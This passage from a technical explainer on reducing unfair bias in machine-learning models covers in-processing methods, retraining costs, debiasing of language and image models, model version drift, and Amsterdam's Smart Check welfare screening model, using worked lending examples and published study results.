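MinDiff, a method from Google, is a common version for neural networks. For equal opportunity, the lender would add extra borrowers who repaid, from both groups, to each training batch. The software calculates the ordinary loss on the main batch and the distance between the two groups' score distributions on the extra borrowers, then adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of the two. The lender repeats this with several values of λ and chooses one of the resulting models by comparing them on held-out cases.

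MinDiff compares whole score distributions because averages can mislead. Under the lender's base model, repayers in A score 73% on average and those in B score 63%. Raising the scores of B's high-band repayers from 88% to 99% would remove nearly half of this gap, but no additional applicants would get a loan.

Penalties can close gaps between groups, but often by worsening results for the better-off group without improving them for the other. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, models recognized wavy hair in celebrity photos. A penalty cut the average gap in error rates between men and women from 18 points to 6, while overall accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%. Accuracy also fell slightly for the group with the worse results. On five of the seven datasets, the penalty left both groups worse off than ordinary training did.

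*Adversarial debiasing* replaces the distance with a second network, trained to predict people's groups from the main model's output. Training rewards the main model when those predictions are wrong. Alcarva tried this and reweighing on the applications from Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. Adversarial debiasing brought the disadvantaged group's approval rate to 0.84 of the other group's, close to the 0.85 for reweighing. The adversarially debiased model's AUC was 0.765, between those of logistic regression and the uncorrected neural network. Before correction, the logistic regression also had a 16.5-point gap in true positive rates, which approval ratios don't measure.

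### The reductions method

With a penalty, the team has to guess which λ will produce an acceptable gap. The *reductions method*, published by Agarwal and co-authors in 2018, lets the team set the permitted gap and then finds the weights. It works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights. Its main algorithm, exponentiated gradient, was one of the two in-processing methods that came closest to thresholds in Cruz and Hardt's study.

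For the lender, with a permitted gap of r, a simplified version of the objective is

error rate + λ × (TPR_A − TPR_B − r)

The method trains a model to minimize this, then raises λ if the gap is above r and lowers it if the gap is below. Each round is an ordinary training run on reweighted data. Refusing a repayer in B adds to the error rate and widens the gap, so that mistake gets a weight of 1 + λ × 9,000/450. Refusing a repayer in A narrows the gap, so that mistake gets a weight of 1 − λ × 9,000/4,860. At λ = 0.01 the weights are 1.20 and 0.98, and at λ = 0.05 they are 2.00 and 0.91. Defaulters keep a weight of 1.

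Reweighing calculates its weights once, from the data alone, whereas the reductions method adjusts to the gap that each new model produces. The reductions method can also target equal opportunity or equalized odds directly, so it is preferable when the lender must meet a specific limit on that gap and has the time and compute for many training runs.

This method produces a collection of models, and the software picks one at random for each decision, so it has the same drawback as randomized thresholds. A variant called *grid search* tries a fixed set of λ values and keeps the best single model. This avoids random selection, but the model may not meet the fairness limit.

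### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach drops the comparison between groups and tries to make the largest group error as small as possible. *GroupDRO*, the best-known method, gives each group a share of the total weight and updates it after each training step:

new share ∝ old share × exp(η × the group's average loss)

Here η sets how fast the shares change, and the method rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the lender's two groups each start with a share of 0.5, η is 1, and the losses equal the base model's error rates, 0.22 in A and 0.30 in B. B's share rises to 0.52 after one step. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 0.69 after ten.

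This method works well when B has few cases but useful features, because a model trained for average accuracy gains little from fitting B's patterns. It works poorly when B's features are uninformative, because the weight keeps moving to B without reducing its errors, and the model gets worse for A. Very flexible networks are also a problem, because they can fit every group's training cases almost perfectly. All the losses are then close to zero, and the method has almost no effect unless the team limits the fit, for example by stopping training early.

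In Tan and colleagues' tests, GroupDRO improved the worst group's results on only two of seven datasets. Ordinary tuning sometimes mattered more. On one dataset, the accuracy gap between men and women ranged from 4.2 to 6.8 points when only the optimizer (the rule that updates a network's weights) changed. A team training a neural network should therefore tune the ordinary model first, then compare any fairness method with the tuned model.

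### Why a constraint can fail on new data

All the methods that change training measure the gap on training cases, which can differ from the gap among new applicants for several reasons.

One is sample size. With 450 repayers in B, the lender's estimate of the gap in true positive rates has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so a model that meets a limit of 1 point on these cases could easily have a true gap of 4 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the model is trained to meet the limit on these same people, and so it partly fits chance patterns in their data.

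A fairness penalty can also fail when the model memorizes its training data. A flexible model can approve every repayer in that data, which makes the true positive rate 100% in both groups. The penalty is then zero, even if the model's decisions about new people are very unequal. The gap can also return when the applicants change, or when training equalized scores but the lender's cut-off falls where the groups still differ.

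A separate validation set doesn't remove the problem if the team uses it to choose between many models. Tan and colleagues sorted each method's chosen model by whether it helped both groups, one group or neither. The model fell into the same category on the test data as on the validation data in only 49 of 90 cases. Last-layer retraining looked better than ordinary training for both groups on all seven validation sets, but on only two of the test sets.

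As with thresholds, the lender therefore needs one held-out set to choose the settings and another to test the final model once. If the gap is much larger on the first held-out set than on the training data, a simpler model or earlier stopping will probably help more than a larger λ.

### Time and energy

One training run is often a small part of the total compute needed. Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Different Horses for Different Courses* that fairness methods are sensitive to their settings, the random seed and the choice of features, so comparing them in a single set-up can unfairly favour some. A team that retrains therefore has to try several settings and repeat each with different seeds. Post-processing avoids this repeated training because the team can test every permitted gap on one trained model, and an additive correction like FRAPPÉ avoids most of it.

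The table assumes one ordinary run takes ten minutes. For the reductions method, it uses Cruz and Hardt's finding that the method took about ten times as long to fit as the base model, with gradient boosting on census data.

| Method | Settings × seeds | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds on the existing model | None to train | Seconds or minutes |
| Reweighing | 1 × 5 | 50 minutes |
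| Penalty | 8 × 5 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Reductions method | 8 × 5 | About 67 hours |

Several machines can share this work, which shortens the wait but not the bill.

In Tan and colleagues' tests, one round of training and evaluation took an average of 58 seconds with ordinary training, 59 with a penalty or GroupDRO, and 85 with an adversarial method. But they tried 100 to 200 settings for each method and dataset, and the whole benchmark took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

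Generating synthetic data can take far longer than the training itself. Xiao and colleagues timed logistic regression on records of credit card default. Ordinary training took 4 seconds, FairGenerate 273 and Fair-SMOTE 345. Correlation tuning took 4 seconds in its basic form and 19 in its optimized form. The ratios are large mainly because logistic regression is so fast, and a lender could easily wait six minutes.

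*Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms*, by De Martino, Voria and colleagues, has the most careful energy measurements. The study covers 3,360 training runs across four model types, four datasets and six fairness methods, with each combination repeated 30 times on the same machine. In the table, a negative gap means the disadvantaged group had the lower true positive rate.

| Method | Energy, German credit | Gap, German credit | Energy, Adult | Gap, Adult |
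|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30 joules | −10 points | 280 joules | −17 points |
| Reweighing | 33 joules | −7 points | 270 joules | −0.2 points |
| Grid search | 140 joules | −7 points | 1,000 joules | −32 points |
| Exponentiated gradient | 1,500 joules | −0.5 points | 5,300 joules | +7 points |

Exponentiated gradient used 16 to 50 times as much energy as ordinary training, depending on the dataset. The extra energy was worth it on the credit data, where the method almost closed the fairness gap. On the Adult dataset, reweighing did better without using extra energy, and grid search nearly doubled the gap. The amounts of energy are small (5,300 joules would run a 10-watt bulb for about nine minutes), but the ratio matters when one ordinary run already takes days.

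### What else retraining changes

A retrained model gives new scores to everyone, including people in groups that had no problem. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many decisions changed. Among 1,500 people, the best candidate in the lender's search for a less discriminatory model made about nine more correct decisions than the old model. It could have corrected nine decisions and changed no others, or corrected 84 and made 75 new errors. The lender should count the changes in each direction and look at some of the newly refused applicants.

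The lender may also use the old scores to set interest rates, estimate losses or decide which applications staff should review. After reweighing, people in B's middle band could have a score of 66% although only 57% of them repay, so a pricing system would charge them too little for the risk. Recalibrating the scores by group would correct the price but undo the reweighing. The lender could instead use the retrained score only for approvals and keep a calibrated score for everything else.

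After retraining, the lender also has to repeat its tests of accuracy, stability and security, and check that the reasons it gives refused applicants still match how the model works. If a regulator, an auditor or an internal committee approved the old version, the new one may need fresh approval, which can take longer than the training. Moving a cut-off needs checks too, but it leaves the scores and everything built on them unchanged.

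To limit the risk, the lender can run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks without acting on the new model's decisions. It can then move a small share of applications to the new model before moving the rest, and keep the old model ready in case something fails.

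## Language and image models that are costly or impossible to retrain

A lender can retrain a credit model in minutes or hours, but it cannot afford to retrain a large language model from scratch. If it uses the language model through a provider, it cannot inspect the weights and controls only what it sends to the model and what it does with the output.

If the model scores applicants, calibration and thresholds still work. If it generates text or images, the team has to change the input, the model or the way people use the output.

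### Getting usable scores from a language model

Some providers return the probability of each possible answer, so a team that asks a yes-or-no question can use the probability of "yes" as a score. If the provider returns only text, the team can ask the model for a number, but the numbers often bunch together. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models how much they would invest in a start-up, and one gave the same three amounts in at least 90% of its answers. Scores this coarse cause the same problem as the second lender's three bands, where thresholds could equalize the groups only if some decisions were random.

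A team can also ask the model the same question repeatedly and count the yeses. Twenty calls per applicant give a score in steps of 5 points, with a standard error of up to 11 points. Scoring the second lender's 1,500 held-out cases this way would take 30,000 calls. The score shows how much the model's answers vary, which is not the same as the applicant's chance of repaying.

The team should calibrate any of these numbers before treating it as a probability. It has to score its held-out cases with the exact prompt, model version and settings it plans to use, then calibrate those scores and compare the groups' ROC curves as usual. If one prompt contains several candidates, the team should also shuffle them, because Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, found that their order markedly influenced which ones the models chose.

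### Language models against conventional methods

For tabular data, a conventional model is usually a better choice than a language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the two in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (April 2026), using six tasks drawn from the Adult, COMPAS and credit card default datasets. They applied eight conventional fairness methods to four types of model, and tried eight ways of choosing 16 labelled examples for a GPT-4o mini prompt.

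The conventional methods averaged about 76% accuracy and a gap of 6 points in true positive rates, while the language model averaged 69% accuracy and a gap of 15 points. Much of the difference in gaps comes from the task of predicting reoffending, where the language model's gap between racial groups averaged 49 points. Without that task, the average gap would be about 5.5 points for the conventional methods and 8.5 points for the language model.

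Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tests with four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Newer language models may do better, but 16 examples in a prompt still carry far less information than the thousands of cases a conventional model learns from.

Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from such a test set to a random sample of the Adult data, the average gap between men and women in favourable predictions rose from 7 to 16 points, while the gap in true positive rates hardly changed. This is expected because balancing the outcomes removes the difference in base rates between the groups, and that difference directly affects the rate of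 favourable predictions but not the true positive rate. A lender should therefore test on the mix of applicants it receives.

If the useful evidence is in letters or other documents, the lender could use a language model to extract facts into a table, then train a small model on that table. It could then retrain the small model or set thresholds on its scores. The lender would still have to check that the language model doesn't miss more facts about one group than another.

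### Testing text and images

When a model's output isn't a score or decision, a team can compare how it treats groups by changing only the group cue in the input. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) had four language models summarize eight versions of each résumé for a given job posting, with only the applicant's name changed. It collected 982,656 responses and concludes that evaluative wording that varies with the name makes hiring decisions less stable.

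A bank that summarizes loan applications could do the same and count how often the summaries mention a steady job. If they mention one for 95% of applications with names typical of group A and 85% of those with names typical of group B, the bank has a 10-point gap to fix. It could require every summary to include an employment field, so that staff notice when the entry is missing. For an image generator, the team could make many pictures from the same neutral prompt and count who appears in them.

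These swap tests don't need past outcomes, because the applicants are identical apart from the cue. But they don't measure equal opportunity. A model could give both names in every pair the same result and still reject creditworthy applicants from group B more often, for example because it is less accurate for applicants with the jobs common in that group.

The available interventions differ mainly in the access they need.

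| Intervention | What the team changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or examples | The prompt | Any |
| Removing group cues | The applicant's documents | Control of the input |
| Activation editing | The model's internal values as it runs | The weights |
| Adapters | A small set of added weights | The weights, or a provider's training service |
| Fine-tuning on selected data | Some or all of the existing weights | The weights, or a provider's training service |

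### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The intervention that takes the least time and compute is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on real résumés, changing the names to signal race and gender. With a simple hiring prompt, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview recommendations close to zero.

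The gap came back when the prompt included details that a real employer might give. Adding Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture raised Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from the description made little difference.

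Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer therefore has to compare the model's decisions across apparent race and gender, using the full prompt it will use in practice, and test again whenever it edits that prompt.

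Telling a model to ignore discrimination-related content could even widen a racial gap in a housing study by Tanlamai and colleagues, which Facchini cites.

Adding examples balanced by group and outcome to the prompt also has mixed effects. In Li and colleagues' tests, this cut GPT-4o mini's gap between men and women on the credit data from 19 points to 3, but accuracy fell from 78% to 71%. On the reoffending data, it cut the gap between racial groups only from 78 points to 68.

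### Removing group cues from the input

A team can delete names, pronouns and other obvious signs of group membership from a document before giving it to the model. In Rozado's hiring experiment, the models' choices differed very slightly by ethnicity, and the difference disappeared when the input had no explicit ethnicity field.

Subtler cues are harder to remove. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral résumés into 4,000 variants for Singapore by adding cues to four ethnicities and two genders that ordinary anonymization would leave in place. Language models could identify the groups accurately from these cues, and they favoured résumés with cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for explanations may have made the bias worse.

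Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem with colleges. They added an alumni group to otherwise anonymous résumés, and the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. They could not rule out that the models were responding to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. An employer could delete colleges from résumés as well, but it would lose information that may matter for the job.

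### Editing internal activations

When a language model processes a document, each layer produces lists of numbers called *activations*. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so a team can try to remove the information along that direction while the model runs.

Karvonen and Marks found the directions with a separate set of artificial texts. For each layer, they averaged the activations for texts that signalled one group and for texts that signalled the other. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. They then set every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

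v_new = v − (v · u − b) × u

Suppose the groups average 3 and 1 along u, so b is 2. The edit subtracts 0.7 from a résumé's activation of 2.7 along u and adds 0.8 to another's activation of 1.2, so both become 2. The parts of the activations at right angles to u stay the same. The researchers edited the race and gender directions together, in every layer.

The method brought the gaps in four open-weight models below 2.5 points in all the realistic tests, and usually below 1 point. It also worked on the college cues, although the directions came from texts with more explicit signals. In the simpler tests, the average share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, so the method did not equalize the groups by rejecting nearly everyone.

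The loss of general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts lacked full job descriptions. Still, for a team that has the weights, activation editing looks more dependable than an instruction. It also doesn't require the employer to know each applicant's group, which avoids the most obvious legal problem with group thresholds.

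### Adapters and fine-tuning

One common kind of adapter adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to a large matrix of frozen weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 weights in total, about 0.4% of the layer's 16.8 million. Training so few weights takes much less memory than training the whole model.

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested a closely related method called BiasEdit, which trains small networks to calculate changes to one layer's weights, intended to make a stereotyped sentence and its opposite equally likely. BiasEdit reduced the preference for stereotypes in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 45% for prompts and 35% to 42.5% for two kinds of activation editing. However, Chand and colleagues trained BiasEdit on examples from the same benchmark they used to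 evaluate it, which may have inflated its result.

Some providers let a team fine-tune a model on examples it selects, without seeing the weights. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the full training data for their six tasks. When they corrected the data with a conventional pre-processing method before fine-tuning, the gap in true positive rates was 54% smaller on average than when they put examples in a prompt instead.

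The pre-processing accounted for much of this. After ordinary fine-tuning to predict reoffending, GPT-4o mini had a gap of 62 points between racial groups. Correlation tuning, which changes some people's recorded group, cut the gap to 5 points with almost no loss of predictive performance. But another method made the model predict a low income for almost everyone in the Adult data. This cut the gap between men and women in favourable predictions from 17 points to 2, but the gap in true positive rates rose slightly, and accuracy fell from 87% to 79%.

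Each fine-tuning run cost only $8.32 on average and took 1.1 hours, but the fine-tuned models were not significantly fairer than conventional models on any task. A lender with tabular data gains little from fine-tuning a language model. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a firm that needs the model to read or write text.

### Larger image models are not reliably fairer

In their February 2026 benchmark, Tan and colleagues also examined whether large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, still need bias mitigation. They compared these models, used without extra training, with ordinary image models trained for each task. The table gives overall accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups for two of the tasks. CLIP is an older kind of model that matches images to captions.

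| Model | Wavy hair: accuracy, gap by gender | Gender: accuracy, gap by race |
|---|---|---|
| Image model trained for the task | 86.6%, 6.8 points | 92.8%, 2.3 points |
| CLIP | 74.1%, 16.0 points | 96.7%, 1.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8%, 4.7 points | 96.8%, 2.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0%, 4.5 points | 97.3%, 0.9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7%, 7.6 points | 97.0%, 1.7 points |

Gemma 3 was more accurate than the trained model at identifying gender and had a smaller gap. For wavy hair, its gap was also smaller, but it was less accurate for both men and women, so a team that compared only the gaps would choose the model that was worse for both groups.

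Bigger versions were not consistently fairer either. Averaged across datasets, LLaVA's gap grew from 3.9 points with 7 billion weights to 7.3 with 34 billion, while Gemma 3's shrank from 10.5 points to 3.2 between its smallest and largest versions. Two methods for debiasing CLIP reduced its 16-point gap on wavy hair only to 15.6 and 13.7. Tan and colleagues recommend comparing different families of model before paying for a larger one. This is good advice for a team that cannot retrain, because switching models may take only a few software changes.

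They also caution against relying on Waterbirds, a bird dataset that many studies of last-layer retraining use. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but not on datasets of people, so success on it may be weak evidence that a method will work in a hiring or medical system.

### Reducing one bias can worsen another

Chand and colleagues ran 160 experiments, testing four debiasing methods on ten language models with between 1 and 7 billion weights. Each experiment targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession), and the researchers then measured all four kinds. They used StereoSet, a benchmark that compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence, its opposite and an unrelated one.

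Their overall score combines L, the percentage of cases where the model prefers a relevant sentence to an unrelated one, with S, the percentage where it prefers the stereotype to its opposite:

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If a fix lowers S to 55 and L to 78, the model becomes less biased but worse at telling sense from nonsense, and its score drops to 70.2.

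The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments. Scores for other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of measurements. For example, methods aimed at racial bias lowered the score for profession by 3.2 points on average. In one case, BiasEdit reduced a bias it hadn't targeted, but L fell by more than 20%.

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three older, smaller models. Correcting gender and race bias also reduced bias about religion, nationality, social class and physical appearance. But the correction overshot in TinyBERT, which went from preferring the stereotype in 58% of pairs to preferring its opposite in 54%, where 50% would be neutral.

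So side effects can be good or bad, and the team has to measure them. Both studies tested preferences between sentences, which may not predict decisions about people. An employer should run its own hiring test for every group it can, including the ones it didn't try to help, and check that the model still performs well on its ordinary tasks.

### A different bias under the same model name

All these fixes assume that the model stays the same. Facchini's November 2026 study tested this assumption with 248,400 calls over 13 months to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. Each call gave the model a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, and the model decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and the founder's name, which signalled gender and origin. Each run took 5,400 calls (36 names × 6 universities × 25 repetitions).

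Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and tried to repeat the test a year later. By then, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the host of the DeepSeek model had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, which included a date marking it as a fixed version. Facchini sent it the same prompts.

The table gives each effect in standard deviations of the amount invested. A positive number means more money.

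| Effect in GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The overall pattern of nine effects changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005). No single change was significant under the strictest test, which allows for differences between individual names. The five-week repeat in October suggests that the change was more than ordinary variation, because most effects moved much less in that time. However, the 2025 responses do not record which model produced them, and Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or replaced it.

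The retired models' successors showed the same general preference in different forms. All 16 runs on the main pitch favoured founders from elite universities. A further test paired six models with six pitches, and 33 of the 36 pairs showed the same preference. Facchini does not claim that this preference is unfair, and used it because it was large enough to track.

With DeepSeek, the preference showed less in how much money founders received and more in whether they were funded at all. The gap in how often the model funded the two kinds of founder grew from 7 to 33 points, while the gap in the amount among funded founders shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400. Checking only the amounts would have made the new model look much fairer.

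Facchini also read the policies and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models.

| Provider or host | Notice promised before retiring a model | Notice given in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date |
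| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months |

These periods are for standard models, and previews can get shorter ones. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the contracts guarantees a stable model. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog but not in the model's answers. Smaller changes may come without an announced date. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

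### How long a correction lasts

A correction fitted to one version of a model can make the next version less fair. Suppose a model underestimates group B's chance of repaying by 5 points, so the lender lowers B's cut-off by 5 points. If the next version has no such error, the lower cut-off gives B a 5-point advantage. If the next version overestimates B's chance by 5 points, the advantage grows to 10 points.

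In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, pairs of matched résumés for 24,024 job postings. They found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations. Scores can also change between versions in other tasks. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared 20 models as reviewers of scientific papers, and the differences between versions persisted when the prompt and software changed. Anthropic alone released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026.

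Like thresholds, activation directions and adapters go out of date when a new version of the model is released. They are made for one set of weights, so the team has to make new ones. Instructions can be reused unchanged, but they may have a different effect on the new model.

A lender can prepare for a new model version by keeping a fixed set of past applications with known outcomes. When the provider announces the new version, the lender can use it to score those applications and refit its thresholds within days, without waiting a year for new loans to be repaid or default. The lender should keep the old version running until the new thresholds pass the release checks, which is possible only if the provider gives enough notice.

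Facchini recommends using a fixed version where the provider offers one, and recording which model answered each request. The team should run a new fairness test after a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed identifier in the response. It should also save the exact prompt and scoring rules, so that it can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

Some changes are unannounced, so the lender should also rerun the test on a schedule and feed the results into its usual alarms. The lender first needs several runs to learn how much the results vary by chance. In Facchini's study, Claude's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, but one repeat was not enough to tell whether the model had changed.

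If a team needs a correction to last, it can run an open-weight model on its own machines. The team then decides when the model changes, and it can edit activations or train adapters. But it has to pay for the hardware and may have to accept a less capable model.

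## When standard methods fail: combining them or designing a new one

If a team has tried adjusting thresholds, applying a small correction and retraining, and the fairness gap is still unacceptable, it can try another published method, combine two methods or design its own. It can't just look up the best method, because rankings change with the dataset, fairness measure, training settings and even random seed.

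### Why the rankings change

In 2024, Ganesh and colleagues revisited a benchmark in which HSIC, an in-processing method, had ranked best. HSIC penalizes a neural network when its predictions depend statistically on group membership. The benchmark had used only one set of training settings and pooled the results from different datasets. Ganesh and colleagues tested the same seven methods with different batch sizes (how many cases the network processes before each update), learning rates (the size of each update) and network shapes.

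Under other settings, HSIC no longer stood out. On the Adult census data, a simple penalty on the gap between groups in favourable decisions did as well, and sometimes better. With large batches and a high learning rate, which a team short of time might choose, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge on a usable model. Under those same settings, two adversarial methods that had looked ordinary gave good fairness scores.

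Dataset size also mattered. HSIC, which compares pairs of people within a batch, did less well on the small COMPAS and German credit datasets, which call for small batches. When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best models from each method's runs, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, so a team short of time can reasonably choose by running time. On the KDD Census data, ordinary training took 6 minutes 45 seconds, the simple penalty 6 minutes 50 seconds and HSIC just over 10 minutes.

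The random seed adds noise to every comparison. On COMPAS, the results of Savani and colleagues' network varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If ten equally good methods varied that much and a team ran each of them once, the apparent winner would beat the average by about 4 points through luck alone. Averaging ten runs of each method would shrink that advantage to about 1.3 points.

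The seed also affects individual predictions, even when the overall figures hardly change. Ganesh and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy and counted the people whose prediction differed between them. On the Adult data, the share was 17% under ordinary training, 30% under the simple penalty and 47% under adversarial debiasing.

In a March 2025 study of engineering practices, Parziale and colleagues compared 45 models and found that the result also depends on the measure. On the COMPAS and crime data, only the average gap in true and false positive rates changed significantly. On the bank marketing data, the ratio of favourable decisions changed significantly, but that gap did not.

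They also calculated a cost-effectiveness ratio:

(performance before − performance after) / (fairness after − fairness before)

A practice that lowered accuracy by 1 point and improved fairness by 5 would score 0.2. Oversampling scored 0.13 on the Adult data and 0.31 on the crime data. Selecting only the most predictive features scored 0.49 on COMPAS but 3.36 on Adult, where it lost far more performance than it gained in fairness.

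These ratios are a weak guide for choosing a practice. The "cost" in them is lost performance, so they don't show how much money or time a practice takes. A ratio is negative when a practice improves both performance and fairness, but also when it harms both. The study recommends practices with ratios between −1 and 0 without separating the two cases. For filling in missing values on the Adult data, the paper gives a ratio of 0.60 in its text and 0.0060 in its table.

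### Who gains and who loses

An average gap also doesn't show which group was made worse off to achieve the improvement. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on five tabular datasets with four types of model. This made 44 tasks, 32 with one attribute, such as sex, and 12 with two at once. The study ran each method 20 times on each task, with a new random split of the data each time.

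The table shows in how many of the 32 single-attribute tasks each method significantly changed a group's true positive rate.

| Method | Disadvantaged group: rose, fell | Advantaged group: rose, fell |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorFair | 28, 2 | 2, 13 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 21, 0 | 9, 21 |
| MAAT | 19, 0 | 2, 16 |
| Reweighing | 18, 0 | 0, 20 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 16, 4 | 4, 17 |
| LTDD | 16, 2 | 1, 14 |
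| Equalized-odds post-processing | 14, 3 | 1, 19 |
| FairMask | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |

No method helped the disadvantaged group in every task, and every method made the advantaged group worse off in at least ten. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern, which differs from the levelling down that Zietlow and colleagues found in computer vision. Chen and colleagues suggest that image models memorize their training data, so the correction doesn't carry over to new people, whereas their own tabular models still got 9% of training cases wrong.

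On average, Fair-SMOTE raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by 8.1 points and lowered the other group's by 3.5. Equalized-odds post-processing raised the disadvantaged group's rate by 2.5 points and lowered the other group's by 4.3. Because the gains and losses did not match, "zero-sum" is too strong a name for these results. Much of the disadvantaged group's gain also seems to come from a lower cut-off rather than better prediction. Its false positive rate rose significantly in 61% of all comparisons, which for a lender means more bad loans.

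When fairness methods covered two attributes, their effect on the middle groups was the hardest to predict. Chen and colleagues ranked four groups, such as white men and non-white women, by how often each had received the favourable outcome in the training data. The lowest group's rate of favourable decisions rose in 57 of 84 comparisons, and the highest group's fell in 41. The second-highest group's rate rose in 23 and fell in 25.

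### When two methods help or undo each other

MirrorFair, which helped the disadvantaged group most often, is itself a combination. It creates a second, counterfactual version of the training data, trains a model on each version, and combines their predictions. This requires at least two training runs, so a team whose model takes a lot of time or compute to train may not be able to use it.

Chen and colleagues also tried applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to everyone, this gave the advantaged group a higher true positive rate in 16 of the 32 tasks, and accuracy did not change significantly in 28. But the gap between the groups in favourable decisions was larger in 16 tasks, and the method needs each person's group at decision time.

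Combining two methods is most likely to help when they fix different problems. For example, new features or a more flexible model can improve a group's ROC curve, and a developer can then choose a threshold that gives a better point on that curve. Two methods that push the same scores in the same direction can overcorrect.

Suppose the second lender uses a cut-off of 30% for group B, which approves the high and middle score bands. It then retrains its model with reweighing, which raises the low band's score from 25% to 32%. If the cut-off stays at 30%, the lender approves everyone in B, including 150 defaulters from the low band. Refitting the cut-off on the new scores prevents this, but it may cancel any gain from the reweighing.

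A team should therefore fit each step on the output of the step before. It should also test four versions on the same held-out data: the base model, each method alone, and both together. If the gap is 10 points with neither method, 6 with the first, 5 with the second and 5 with both, the first method adds nothing to the second and the team should drop it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model shows how a standard method can succeed in testing and fail in use. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers decided which welfare applications to send to investigators, and more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this screening, flag fewer people and find more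 real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year.

The model gave each application a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that obtained the model and had the city run tests on the confidential data, found two weaknesses in the training data. Investigators' judgments were partly subjective, and more than half the cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in practice.

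The first tests, in 2022, showed a bias against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Share of people | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

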